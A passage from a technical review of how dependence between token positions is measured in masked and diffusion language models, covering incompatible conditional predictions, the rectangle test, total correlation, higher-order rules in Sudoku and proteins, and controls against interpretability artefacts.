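Score a, which the brute-force calculation computes, is the drop in entropy from the reported marginal. Score b is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new predictions from the reported marginal. Score c is the mutual information of the joint distribution r(x) q_x(y), whose marginal for Y is q.

Subtracting c from a gives

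a = c + H(p) − H(q)

To relate b to c, write the ratio q_x/p as (q_x/q) × (q/p), which splits the logarithm in two:

b = Σ r(x) q_x(y) ln [q_x(y)/q(y)] + Σ r(x) q_x(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)]

The sum on the left is c. In the sum on the right, the logarithm does not depend on x, so averaging over x replaces q_x with q. Therefore

b = c + KL(q ‖ p)

For example, suppose X is equally likely to hold either of two tokens, and the model assigns probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) to the two tokens at Y while X is hidden. Once X is visible, the prediction for Y becomes (0.6, 0.4) or (0.8, 0.2), depending on the token at X. The implied marginal for Y is the average of these two predictions, (0.7, 0.3), which doesn't match the original (0.9, 0.1).

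| Score | Calculation, in bits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4690 − 0.8464 | −0.38 |
| b | 0.0349 + 0.2217 | 0.26 |
| c | 0.8813 − 0.8464 | 0.03 |

The same predictions give an impossible negative value, moderate dependence or almost none, depending on the formula.

Incompatible predictions can also make independent positions look dependent. Suppose the model's probabilities for Y are (0.5, 0.5) when X is hidden and (0.9, 0.1) when X is visible, whichever token X holds. Then c is zero because the token at X makes no difference, but a and b are both 0.53 bits. A model that becomes more confident whenever it sees more text would therefore seem to link positions even when the token at one doesn't affect its prediction at the other.

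Wang and colleagues train their predictor on score a. This score is exact only if the predictions are compatible, but they describe it as exact without reporting whether the reported and implied marginals agree. The 0.44 nats in their Sudoku illustration could therefore be higher or lower than c. Negative scores could also mislead their sampler, because a predictor that learned to output them would make filling two cells together seem less harmful.

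The brute-force runs already supply every prediction needed for q, so researchers could report b, c and KL(q ‖ p) alongside a without extra forward passes. Score c is never negative, but c from X to Y can differ from c from Y to X.

### The rectangle test

Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, test compatibility without using the marginals. Take a text with token A at position i and B at position j, and choose replacements A′ and B′. There are two ways to get from the original text to the one with both replacements:

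1. Change A to A′, then B to B′.
2. Change B to B′, then A to A′.

The score for each change is the new token's log-probability minus the old token's, both taken from one run of the model with that position hidden. If the predictions come from a joint distribution P, each score equals the change in ln P between two texts, so the scores along either route add up to ln P(A′, B′) − ln P(A, B). The rectangle test measures the difference δ between the two totals, and a nonzero δ proves that the predictions are incompatible.

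Written out, with p_i and p_j for the predictions at the two positions,

δ = ln [p_i(A′|B)/p_i(A|B)] + ln [p_j(B′|A′)/p_j(B|A′)] − ln [p_j(B′|A)/p_j(B|A)] − ln [p_i(A′|B′)/p_i(A|B′)]

Now group the terms by position. The two terms with p_j give the change in the log-odds of B′ against B when position i changes from A to A′. Call this the effect of i on j:

e(i→j) = ln [p_j(B′|A′)/p_j(B|A′)] − ln [p_j(B′|A)/p_j(B|A)]

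The two terms with p_i are the corresponding effect of j on i, with a minus sign. So

δ = e(i→j) − e(j→i)

The test therefore measures the asymmetry of a log-odds map, and symmetrising the map removes that asymmetry. If one effect is 2.0 and the other is 1.3, δ is 0.7, but the symmetrised map shows 1.65, just as it would if both effects were 1.65. The equality assumes that the token being predicted is hidden from the model. The categorical Jacobian leaves that token visible, so its asymmetry is only a rough guide to compatibility.

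Sana and colleagues tested 300 random rectangles per model on web text, choosing replacements from each model's own 50 most likely tokens.

| Model | Parameters, in millions | Average size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 110 | 0.644 |
| BERT large | 335 | 0.798 |
| RoBERTa base | 125 | 0.705 |
| RoBERTa large | 355 | 0.735 |
| ModernBERT base | 150 | 0.753 |
| GPT-2 (autoregressive) | 124 | 0 |

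A gap of 0.644 to 0.798 means that the relative probabilities of the texts from the two routes typically differ by a factor of about two. The gaps were larger where the tokens influenced each other more, which is also where a dependence map has its highest scores.

*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* reports similar results for 7,431 sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Each set has eight conditional probabilities. If they were compatible, any one could be calculated from the other seven. The logarithms of the calculated value and the model's own value differed by an average of 0.836 for RoBERTa base and 0.792 for RoBERTa large. This difference is algebraically equal to the size of δ, so the two studies measured the same quantity on different texts.

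GPT-2's result of zero is guaranteed because Sana and colleagues calculated its ratios from the probabilities of whole texts. Autoregressive models can still give inconsistent probabilities on other tasks. In *CONTESTS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) prompted models to fill two neighbouring blanks in either order and compared the joint probabilities. All the models they tested were inconsistent, autoregressive models more so than masked ones. Larger masked models were more consistent in this test, but BERT large did worse than BERT base on the rectangles, so it is unclear whether size helps.

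A model can also pass the rectangle test and still give misleading scores, because the test ignores predictions made while both positions are hidden. If the predictions for X given Y in the worked example fit those for Y given X perfectly, δ would be zero, but a would still be −0.38 bits. Kim's measure, which covers this case, is the logarithm of the ratio between the joint probabilities in the two filling orders. For the "New York" example it is ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.41. It is zero for every pair of tokens only if both orders give the same joint distribution.

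### When the filling order changes the probability

The same comparison works for longer texts. One can reveal the tokens of a fixed text in different orders and add up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens for each order. The chain-rule deviation is the variation in this total between orders, and it is zero for compatible predictions.

Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, measured how prediction order affects the log-probability that the text model LLaDA-2.1-mini gives to 1,000 passages, each with 128 hidden tokens. The average per token was −3.00 nats from left to right, and −3.49 when the tokens the model found least likely came first. The gap of 0.49 nats per token adds up to about 63 nats over 128 tokens, a factor of around 10²⁷ in probability. No real sampler could use the second order, because choosing it requires knowing the correct text, but compatible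 predictions would give the same total even in that order.

Asadov and colleagues found smaller deviations in blocks of four neighbouring tokens. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of two masked diffusion models, Dream-Coder and LLaDA. The median deviation was 0.10 to 0.20 bits when only the block was hidden, and 0.28 to 0.59 bits when all the text after it was hidden too. Deviations were lower for code than for prose. Reading the predictions at the wrong index inflates this measure, so they first checked the index for each model.

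They also estimated each block's total correlation, which measures the total dependence among its four tokens. They revealed the tokens in 64 random orders, averaged the resulting joint entropies, and subtracted that average from the sum of the marginal entropies. For two positions, this estimate would be score a averaged over both directions.

In any joint distribution, this quantity is at least zero and at most the sum of the marginal entropies minus the largest of them. Depending on the model and how much text was hidden, up to 25 percent of blocks fell below this range by more than two standard errors, and up to 9.5 percent were above it. Most violations were tiny, and some probably arose because the standard errors were too small when the model was nearly certain. For three of the models, at most 5.9 percent of blocks were outside the range by more than 0.2 bits. For the instruction-tuned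 Dream model, 14.6 percent were when only the block was hidden, and 8.1 percent were when the later text was hidden too.

An estimate inside the possible range can still be wrong. Asadov and colleagues compared some of their estimates with the cost of filling all four positions at once, which they measured as the KL divergence between the model's one-at-a-time distribution and the product of its marginals. For two positions, this cost is score b averaged over both directions. The formulas above show where the gap comes from:

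b − a = Σ [p(y) − q(y)] ln p(y)

It depends only on the reported and implied marginals. It is positive when filling the positions one at a time tends to produce tokens that are unlikely under the reported marginals.

For the base models, the cost typically exceeded the estimate by 0.4 to 1.1 bits, both on prose and when the later text was hidden. The cost and the estimate still ranked the blocks almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.95. For the instruction-tuned Dream model on prose, the gap was 4.4 to 5.6 bits, so its estimates are a poor guide to the cost. These gaps were measured on only 6 to 13 blocks per setting.

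All three formulas can also agree and still be misleading. In an example by Asadov and colleagues, a model fills two bits, and the first one it fills is a fair coin flip. In one order, the second bit matches the first 90 percent of the time, and in the other order it differs 90 percent of the time. Scores a, b and c are all 0.53 bits in both directions, so even an unsymmetrised map would look consistent. But a sampler that picks the order at random produces all four combinations equally often, so the two bits in its output are independent. The rectangle test detects the contradiction because the two effects are +4.4 and −4.4, which gives δ a size of 8.8.

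### Choosing or repairing a joint distribution

One remedy is to measure the distribution of a particular sampler. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUEL* that a trained network produces a different distribution for each way of choosing which positions to fill next. If a fixed rule chooses the positions, such as always filling the one with the most confident prediction, then each text can arise in only one order. Its probability is the product of the predictions along that order, even if the predictions along other orders would give a different probability. The dependence in this distribution is well defined, and counting tokens in the sampler's outputs measures it directly.

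Averaging the joint probabilities over orders also gives a valid joint distribution, from which one can compute the mutual information. Averaging the scores from each order instead can give a different result. With the two contradictory bits, the average score is 0.53 bits, but the mutual information of the averaged distribution is zero.

A further option is to construct a joint distribution that fits the model's predictions as closely as possible. Torroba Hennigen and Kim compared several ways of doing this for pairs of hidden words in BERT:

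- The Markov random field multiplies p(x|y) by p(y|x) and rescales. This exaggerates dependence even when the predictions are compatible. For a model that matches the two city words nine times in ten, it has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5.
- The Hammersley–Clifford–Besag construction fixes a reference pair (x′, y′) and sets the joint probability proportional to [p(x|y)/p(x′|y)] × [p(y|x′)/p(y′|x′)]. It recovers the correct joint distribution if the predictions are compatible.
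- The Arnold–Gokhale method searches for the joint distribution whose conditionals have the smallest total KL divergence from the model's.

They scored each distribution by its perplexity on the actual words, which is lower for better predictions. The values are for short English sentences.

| Joint distribution | BERT base, random pairs | BERT base, adjacent words | BERT large, adjacent words |
|---|---|---|---|
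| Product of the marginals | 19.0 | 74.7 | 104.1 |
| Markov random field | 21.7 | 126.1 | 93.3 |
| Hammersley–Clifford–Besag | 22.6 | 589.0 | 458.3 |
| Arnold–Gokhale | 12.7 | 21.6 | 15.6 |

The Hammersley–Clifford–Besag construction would be exact if the model's predictions were compatible, but it did far worse than assuming independence on adjacent words. The Arnold–Gokhale method did best throughout, but a map based on it describes a corrected version of the model. For adjacent words in BERT base, the method's conditionals differed from the model's by 0.018 on average over the whole vocabulary, but by 0.181 when the visible word was the one actually in the text.

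The method took more than 28,000 model runs per word pair. For Sudoku it would need little extra compute, because the brute-force calculation already provides the conditionals in both directions for every pair of empty cells.

Changes to training could make a model's predictions more consistent with each other. *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2022) trains models on a smaller set of conditionals, which leaves fewer ways for a model to define the same distribution. These models predicted text and images better. Kim proposes penalising disagreement between filling orders during training, but has not tested this.

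### Which conclusions survive

Large differences between scores are fairly reliable when the marginals are nearly uniform. On an empty Sudoku grid, if the reported marginal is uniform but the implied probability of each digit is about 10 percent too high or too low, scores a and b exceed c by only about 0.005 nats. That gap is too small to hide the difference between peers, which score 0.118 nats, and other cells, but it is more than a third of the indirect score of 0.0138 nats.

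Small inconsistencies change a score more when the model is already fairly certain. If its marginal is (0.9, 0.1) but its conditionals imply (0.89, 0.11), the marginal's entropy is off by 0.02 nats. The same one-percentage-point shift from (0.5, 0.5) changes the entropy by only 0.0002 nats. The exact size of a score on a partly filled board, such as Wang and colleagues' 0.44 nats, therefore means little unless the marginals have been checked.

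A model's predictions do not have to be compatible to be compared with outside evidence. Zhang and colleagues designed the categorical Jacobian to extract coevolutionary signal from ESM-2. Its scores match known contacts, and this result holds even if the scores do not belong to any joint distribution, because the contacts come from measured structures.

A low score is weaker evidence that a rule is missing. The earlier proof showed that two positions with zero mutual information cannot follow a rule forbidding a combination of their tokens. It applies to c, because c belongs to an actual joint distribution, but not to a, which can be zero even when c is positive.

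The best evidence for a rule such as "no repeated digit" comes from the model's conditional predictions. If writing a 5 into either of two peer cells reduces the probability of a 5 in the other to almost zero, the model follows the rule for that digit on that board, whichever cell it fills first. Its probabilities for the permitted digits may still be inconsistent with each other. If the probability of a 5 drops in only one direction, the model follows the rule in one filling order but not the other, and a symmetrised map would not show this.

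## Which rules do measurements on pairs miss?

In Tulsiani's example, three bits always contain an even number of ones. Any two of the bits are independent, but together they determine the third. A map of pairwise dependence is therefore empty both for a model that always follows this parity rule and for one that picks each bit by a separate coin flip, which breaks the rule half the time.

Measurements on groups larger than pairs can also miss rules that involve more positions than the group contains. If the only constraint on n fair bits is that they contain an even number of ones, any n − 1 of them are independent, so a dependence score for groups of n − 1 positions would also be zero.

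### Total correlation

Total correlation measures the dependence within a whole set of positions. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

TC = H(X₁) + … + H(X_n) − H(X₁, …, X_n)

For two positions, this is the mutual information. For the three bits, which have four equally likely combinations, it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

Baule uses the chain rule to split total correlation into mutual information between one position and a group. Reveal the positions one at a time, and add up what each shares with all those before it:

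TC = I(X₂; X₁) + I(X₃; X₁, X₂) + … + I(X_n; X₁, …, X_n₋₁)

The order of the variables affects the individual terms but not their sum. For the three bits, the terms are 0 and 1. All the dependence is between one bit and the other two together, and a pairwise map has no entry for that.

An example from Asadov and colleagues is less extreme. Four fair coins always show exactly two heads, and the six possible arrangements are equally likely. The joint entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, so the total correlation is 4 − 2.585 = 1.415 bits. If one coin shows heads, only one of the other three does, so any two coins match with probability 1/3 and their mutual information is 0.082 bits. The chain rule splits the total correlation into 0.082 bits from the second coin, 0.333 from the third, and 1 from the fourth, because the first three coins determine the fourth.

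### When pairs are enough

The six pair scores for the coins add up to only 0.490 bits, but this doesn't mean that the rule lies beyond pairs. Count heads as +1 and tails as −1, and let S be the sum of the four coins. S² consists of four squares, each equal to 1, plus twice the product of each pair. A product averages 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so

average of S² = 4 + 2 × 6 × (−1/3) = 0

A square can average zero only if it is always zero, so every outcome has exactly two heads. The full tables of joint probabilities for the pairs therefore contain the whole rule, even though each pair's score is low. The pair tables for the parity rule do not contain that rule, because they are the same as those of independent coins.

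One can measure the dependence beyond pairs by subtracting the actual joint entropy from the highest joint entropy that any distribution with the same pair tables could have. The difference is zero if the distribution is a product of factors that each involve at most two positions, as in a Potts model. It is also zero for the four coins.

Pair tables also capture the rules of Sudoku. The uniform distribution over valid grids is proportional to a product of 810 factors, one for each pair of cells that share a row, column or box. Each factor is 0 if the two cells match and 1 otherwise. Any distribution with the same pair tables produces only valid grids, and the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of these.

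| Distribution | Total correlation, in bits | Sum of all pair scores | Part beyond pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits, even number of ones | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four coins, two heads | 1.415 | 0.490 | 0 |
| Three copied coins, 10 percent errors | 1.062 | 1.382 | 0 |
| Empty Sudoku grid | 184 | 157 | 0 |

The sum of a map can be lower or higher than the total correlation. For the copied coins it is higher because the map also counts the indirect dependence between the outer coins. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show how much a map has missed.

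McGee, Hauri and colleagues (2021) point out in *The generative capacity of probabilistic protein sequence models* that a Potts model cannot represent a parity rule. Adding a coupling for every set of three residues would fix this for rules about three positions, but the model would then need about a billion parameters for a protein of 100 residues, compared with about two million for pairwise couplings.

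### When visible tokens expose a rule

Revealing one of the three parity bits makes the other two share 1 bit of information. This works more generally. Applying the chain rule again, to each group term, turns the total correlation into a sum of conditional scores for pairs:

TC = Σ I(X_i; X_j | X₁, …, X_i₋₁), summed over all pairs with i < j

If the positions are dependent at all, at least one of these terms must be positive. So if one fills the positions in a fixed order and computes a map at each stage for every combination of tokens that might be visible, at least one map must show a dependence. With the four coins, the average score of a pair rises from 0.082 bits with no coins visible to 0.252 with one and 0.667 with two.

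The number of positions to reveal depends on the rule. A parity rule over n bits makes two of them dependent only when the other n − 2 are revealed. But revealing everything else can hide dependence, as in Sudoku.

The useful range can be very narrow. In *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, Chen and Wang (2026) study distributions that are uniform over a large set of random bit strings. For 100 bits and the density they used in a simulation, the set would have about 485 million strings. The total correlation is about 71 bits, yet the pairs are almost exactly independent when nothing is visible. With 20 bits visible, about 460 strings still fit, and two hidden bits typically share only about 0.001 nats. With 35 visible, usually only one string fits, so the hidden bits are certain and all scores are zero. Clear dependence between pairs appears only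 around 29 visible bits, so neither a map of an empty sequence nor one of a nearly complete sequence would show it.

### A test with four hidden rules

*DAPD* includes a test of whether a network's attention reveals rules of this kind. The artificial data has nine positions, each holding 0, 1 or 2. The first five, X₁ to X₅, are independent and uniform. The other four are sums of neighbours, modulo 3 (the remainder after division by 3):

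Y_i = X_i + X_i₊₁ mod 3

Knowing X₁ gives no information about Y₁, because X₂ could still be any of the three digits. Y₁ and Y₂ both depend on X₂, but X₁ and X₃ vary freely, so all nine combinations of Y₁ and Y₂ are equally likely. By the same reasoning, all 36 pairs are independent. The nine separate entropies add up to 9 ln 3, but the joint entropy is 5 ln 3 because the first five positions determine the other four. The total correlation is therefore 4 ln 3 ≈ 4.39 nats, or ln 3 for each rule, and measurements on pairs detect none of it.

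Making the third member of a rule visible reveals the link between the other two. Once Y₁ is visible, X₁ determines X₂, and their mutual information rises from 0 to ln 3 = 1.10 nats. With one position visible, only pairs that share a rule with it become dependent. With both Y₁ and Y₂ visible, X₁ also determines X₃, though this dependence is indirect. When all seven positions outside a pair are visible, only two of the 12 linked pairs are still dependent (X₁ with Y₁, and X₅ with Y₄). In the other ten, the visible tokens already determine both members.

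The experiment used 30 small masked diffusion models with eight layers each. Each pair's score was the attention between its two positions, averaged over both directions and all heads in the last two layers. The score separated linked from unlinked pairs with an AUROC of 0.928, and linked pairs received 2.2 times as much attention on average. The AUROC was still 0.923 when all nine positions were hidden. A perfect model's mutual information map is empty then, so attention provided information about the rules that the map could not.

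However, the order of the positions makes the test easier than it looks, because linked pairs are always one, four or five places apart. Ranking pairs by distance alone, with five places first, then four, then one, would give an AUROC of 0.951. The networks may therefore have learned which distances matter rather than which positions are linked. Shuffling the nine positions would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

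The result also depends on which layers are used. The first layer alone gave an AUROC of 0.73, and all eight together gave 0.87. The researchers could compare these choices only because they knew the rules. The experiment shows that attention can reflect three-way rules in a small network, but it is weak evidence about large text models, whose rules are unknown and much more varied.

### How much dependence in text lies beyond pairs?

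Asadov and colleagues measured total correlation in blocks of neighbouring tokens from English prose and Python code. The table gives average estimates for four diffusion language models. The estimates for the instruction-tuned Dream model are the least reliable because its predictions were the most inconsistent.

| Model | Four tokens, only the block hidden | Four tokens, later text also hidden | Eight tokens, only the block hidden | Eight tokens, later text also hidden |
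|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream base | 1.70 bits | 4.90 | 8.36 | 15.97 |
| Dream instruct | 0.54 | 2.54 | – | – |
| LLaDA base | 1.78 | 5.47 | 9.31 | 18.29 |
| LLaDA instruct | 1.67 | 5.03 | – | – |

With Dream instruct excluded, blocks of four typically had about half the total correlation that their separate entropies would allow. But the estimates do not show how much of this dependence lies beyond pairs. The four coins, for example, have more total correlation than the three parity bits, even though the coins' dependence is entirely pairwise.

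The same runs could give the average pair score, because they record the entropy after each revealed token. Separating the dependence beyond pairs is much harder, because it requires the full table for every pair. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each table has 10 billion entries.

Baule solves a case in which pair scores are enough. In text where each token depends only on the one before it, filling three neighbouring blanks at once costs I(first; second) + I(second; third). The first and third tokens are also dependent, but the middle one fully accounts for it. If a model fills a long text in N equal steps, with N large, the error per token is approximately

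[I(1) − ½ I(2)] / N

where I(m) is the mutual information between tokens m places apart. Baule applies the theory to English, but through a model in which each letter depends only on the previous letter. That model has no dependence beyond pairs by construction, so the result cannot show whether real English does.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They built networks whose depth limits how many tokens can interact in a single term of the model. Two layers allow interactions among up to three tokens, four layers up to nine, and six layers up to 33. They trained these networks on simple children's stories and used them to generate imitations. Then they trained an ordinary masked model on the real stories and tested it on the imitations as it learned.

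Its error on the three-token imitation hardly changed after 10,000 training steps, and on the nine-token imitation it levelled off after about 30,000. On the 33-token imitation, it was still falling at 100,000. A small autoregressive model learned the imitations in the same order. The networks that allowed larger interactions also predicted the real stories better.

This suggests that text contains dependence among many tokens at once and that models learn it late in training. However, some of the improvement may come from the deeper networks having more layers to fit the data with, rather than from the number of tokens that interact. Even the simplest imitation included three-token interactions, so the experiment does not measure what pairs alone would miss.

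### Third-order effects in proteins

In protein families, pairs seem to explain most of the statistical dependence. *How pairwise coevolutionary models capture the collective residue variability in proteins* (2018) reports that models fitted only to single and pair frequencies also reproduced connected correlations among three positions. A connected correlation is the part of a three-way frequency that single and pair frequencies don't directly account for. Chains of pairwise couplings can produce such correlations, so finding one doesn't by itself indicate a three-way rule.

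Khatri and colleagues made a similar comparison for larger groups of positions. On natural sequences, a Potts model matched the connected correlations about as well as a second natural sample did. On artificial sequences from MSA Transformer, the model fell short of that standard, possibly because those sequences contained patterns that pairs don't capture. The test therefore seems able to detect such patterns, which makes the natural result more convincing. But it averages over 3,000 random sets of positions, and a protein of 100 residues has 161,700 sets of three, so it could easily miss a strict rule that affects only a few of them.

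Laboratory experiments address the different question of how mutations combine to affect a protein's function. Biologists call it epistasis when the effect of one mutation depends on another. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* gives a third-order example in the protein GB1. When position 39 held isoleucine, mutations at positions 41 and 54 worked better together than expected from their separate effects, but they worked worse than expected when position 39 held tyrosine or tryptophan. A single score for positions 41 and 54 would miss this reversal.

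Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* concludes that single mutations and pairs of mutations account for virtually all the genetic variation within proteins, and attributes many earlier reports of higher-order effects to how the data were analyzed. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* likewise found that third-order effects explained very little of the variance.

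*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* disputes this conclusion for many of the same datasets. It accepts that pairs explain almost all the variance in some of them, but argues that higher-order effects can still determine which evolutionary paths are open. In other datasets, many variants are nonfunctional and fall below the detection limit. The paper argues that this often indicates strong higher-order effects rather than an experiment with too narrow a range. For example, several mutations might each do nothing alone but allow binding when combined.

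Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A strict rule that affects only a few combinations explains little variance, however important it is for those combinations. A small share of variance is therefore not enough reason to dismiss higher-order effects when looking for learned rules.

It is also uncertain whether neural networks learn these effects. In *Beyond Tokens*, Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (2026) trained small networks on GB1 variants with at most two mutations and split the measured function into effects of one, two, three and four positions. The networks therefore had to extrapolate to variants with three or four mutations. Making an ordinary network deeper helped it recover third-order effects, but simple probes of its last layer predicted fourth-order effects worse than a constant guess would.

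A later study, *ORBIT-FMIB* (Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues, 2026), followed the same kinds of effects through the layers of ESM-2. For each order of effect, the researchers trained small networks to estimate how strongly a layer's activations depended on the measured effects. In the first run, the estimate at the last layer was 97 percent of its peak for second-order effects but only 81 percent for fourth-order effects. When they retrained the small networks with the same code, data and random seeds, both figures were 96 percent. The apparent loss of higher-order information almost disappeared, and its direction changed depending on how they paired the test data.

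## How can a learned rule be told from an artefact?

A dependence map, like the estimates for ESM-2, can reflect how it was made rather than what the model has learned. The program may read the wrong output, the network's design may already contain the pattern, or a trained predictor may have memorised it. The map may also be no better than a simple guess.

### Is the program reading the right output?

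A program that reads a model at the wrong index still returns plausible numbers. When Asadov and colleagues deliberately did this with Dream, the chain-rule deviation rose 14 to 41 times, from 0.18–0.59 bits to 6.9–8.3 bits, which would have made Dream's predictions look wildly inconsistent. The relation between the model's confidence and its errors also vanished or reversed, with rank correlations changing from about −0.7 to +0.07 and +0.19. Only the negative estimates of total correlation revealed the mistake, because total correlation cannot be negative.

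A Sudoku map might not contain such a warning. If a program read a perfect model's predictions for an empty grid one index late, each cell would get the prediction for the next cell. Neighbouring cells share many peers, so nearly 60 percent of the high scores would still fall on true peers, and the map would look as if the model had half learned the rules.

Asadov and colleagues run three checks before they measure anything:

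1. **Find the index.** Hide some tokens of a real text and record the probability the model gives the true tokens at three neighbouring indices. The model can't copy hidden tokens, so only the right index should do well. It must win by at least 1 bit, whether one token is hidden or four. In all four models it won by at least 6.9 bits.
2. **Repeat the run.** The same input must give identical outputs twice. Changing how many sequences the computer processes together must not change the top predictions, and may change the entropies only slightly. Running Dream on one sequence at a time, which the measurements never did, changed the entropy at one position by 11.3 bits.
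3. **Let the model write.** Fill a fully hidden text with the most likely tokens and read it. At the wrong index, one token filled 21 to 32 of the 32 positions in prose. At the right index, no token repeated more than three times in a row.

They also tested their estimator on artificial tasks with known total correlation, and it was accurate to within 0.0087 bits. The probabilities in these tests were calculated exactly instead of being taken from a network, so the result confirms the estimator's arithmetic but not its accuracy when applied to a network.

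A 4 × 4 Sudoku would serve the same purpose for a pairwise map. A computer can list all 288 valid grids and answer every query from the list. On an empty grid, the program should return ln(4/3) = 0.288 nats between a cell and each of its seven peers, half that for each of the four cells linked to it indirectly, and zero for each of the other four.

None of this catches artefacts in a model that the program reads correctly, such as the blocks that six-base tokens produce in DNA maps.

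### Was the pattern there before training?

Some Sudoku networks receive the rows, columns and boxes as part of their design. *Dirichlet Diffusion Score Model for Biological Sequence Generation* (Avdeyev, Shi and colleagues, 2023) supplies 27 yes/no values for every pair of cells, recording whether the two share a row, column or box. A layer of the network turns these values into a number and adds it to the attention between the two cells. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each cell three learned vectors, for its row, column and box, then joins them and adds the result to the cell's internal representation.

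Neither design tells the network that peers must hold different digits. Avdeyev and colleagues' model solved at least 93.9 percent of easy puzzles on the first try, whereas two other diffusion methods with the same architecture solved fewer than 10 percent. But a dependence map mainly shows which cells are related, and both designs already give the network that information.

The right comparison is an untrained copy of the model, with the same architecture and position encoding but random weights. Its raw scores would probably be tiny, but a ranking depends only on their order, so peers could still rank highest.

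On other measures, untrained copies have scored nearly as well as trained networks. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used probes to read chemical properties from a network that designs molecules. For drug-likeness, the probes scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found a similar problem with automatic scores for how interpretable a network's features are.

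The control doesn't always give this result. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for readable features scored 0.801 on a trained language model and 0.608 on the same model with random weights. None of the 175 features in the random model reached the threshold of 0.75.

A stricter control for Sudoku would be a copy of the model trained on grids of random digits. Any trace of rows, columns and boxes in its map would have to come from the model's design. The neural-estimation paper by Wang and colleagues includes neither control and doesn't describe the position encoding, so the design may have contributed to its maps.

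Scrambling the board is another way to test for built-in structure. *SATNet* (2019) introduced a network layer that learns logical constraints. The researchers applied the same scramble to every puzzle and retrained from scratch. SATNet solved 98.3 percent of test puzzles with either layout, while a network designed for images fell from 15.1 percent to zero. To test a dependence map this way, one could scramble the cells, keep the position encoding in its old order, retrain the network, and unscramble the finished map. If the network learned the rules from the data, the map should still show the true peers.

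The answers can also leak in through the training code or data. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023) found that SATNet's training on pictures of puzzles had included labels for the digits, and that SATNet solved none of the puzzles without those labels. The result above was unaffected. For proteins, Thorstenson argues that tests should account for overlap with the training data by default.

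### Does a trained predictor read the model?

A predictor trained on known answers can learn the task itself, and then its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model has learned. Wang and colleagues' claim that their predictor "uncovers the model's learned internal representations" is open to this objection.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect artefacts in probing. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from a language model's internal representations. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

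| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels almost as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that the model's representations cannot already encode random labels. If they can, a probe may score highly on the control task without having memorised the labels.

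The easiest thing for a Sudoku predictor to memorise is the average map, which takes only 3,240 numbers to store. Wang and colleagues' predictor has far more parameters than that.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem. Its probes predicted which internal states would lead to a right answer when transferred to another run. States from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

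The same control would work for Sudoku. For each pair of cells, one would shuffle the brute-force scores among the boards on which both cells are empty, then train a second predictor on the shuffled scores. Shuffling keeps the average map but breaks the link between scores and particular boards. If the original predictor does no better than the second on new boards, it has learned only the average map.

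A predictor that passes could still be working out the map from the visible clues, which the hidden states also encode, instead of reading what the model has inferred from them. A second model trained on grids with altered boxes could test this:

1. Train model A on ordinary grids. Then move rows 1 to 9 of each grid to positions 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 and 9, and train model B on the result. Each of B's boxes now consists of three separate strips, for example the first three cells of rows 1, 4 and 7.
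2. Find completed grids that satisfy both sets of rules, hide some cells, and compute A's brute-force map for each board.
3. Train one predictor to produce A's map from A's hidden states, and another of the same size to produce A's map from B's hidden states.
4. Compare their errors on new boards.

If the predictor reproduces A's map equally well from either model's hidden states, it does not need A's knowledge of the rules. If it does much better with A's hidden states, it is using information specific to A. However, B's hidden states might be harder to read, so one should also run the test in reverse, with B's map as the target.

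The rows have to move between bands, because reordering them within a band, which *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) does to vary its training puzzles, leaves the box rule unchanged. The move above keeps the row and column rules but swaps all 162 pairs of cells that share only a box for 162 different pairs.

These controls matter for claims about what the hidden states contain. If the predictor is only a faster way to compute the map, showing that it matches the brute-force map on new boards more closely than the average map does is enough.

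### Is the agreement better than chance?

The 81 cells of a Sudoku grid form 3,240 pairs, of which 810 are peers, so choosing pairs at random gives a precision of 25 percent. For contacts in ubiquitin, random choice gives about 5 percent. A precision of 50 percent is therefore twice the chance level for Sudoku and ten times that for ubiquitin. For this reason, Batra and Keluskar divide precision by the share of pairs that are contacts.

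Precision depends on how many pairs one selects. AUROC avoids that choice, but both scores can be high even when the model hasn't learned one of the rules. The table reports both for the exact empty-grid maps of models that have perfectly learned different rules, always compared with ordinary Sudoku and with ties broken at random.

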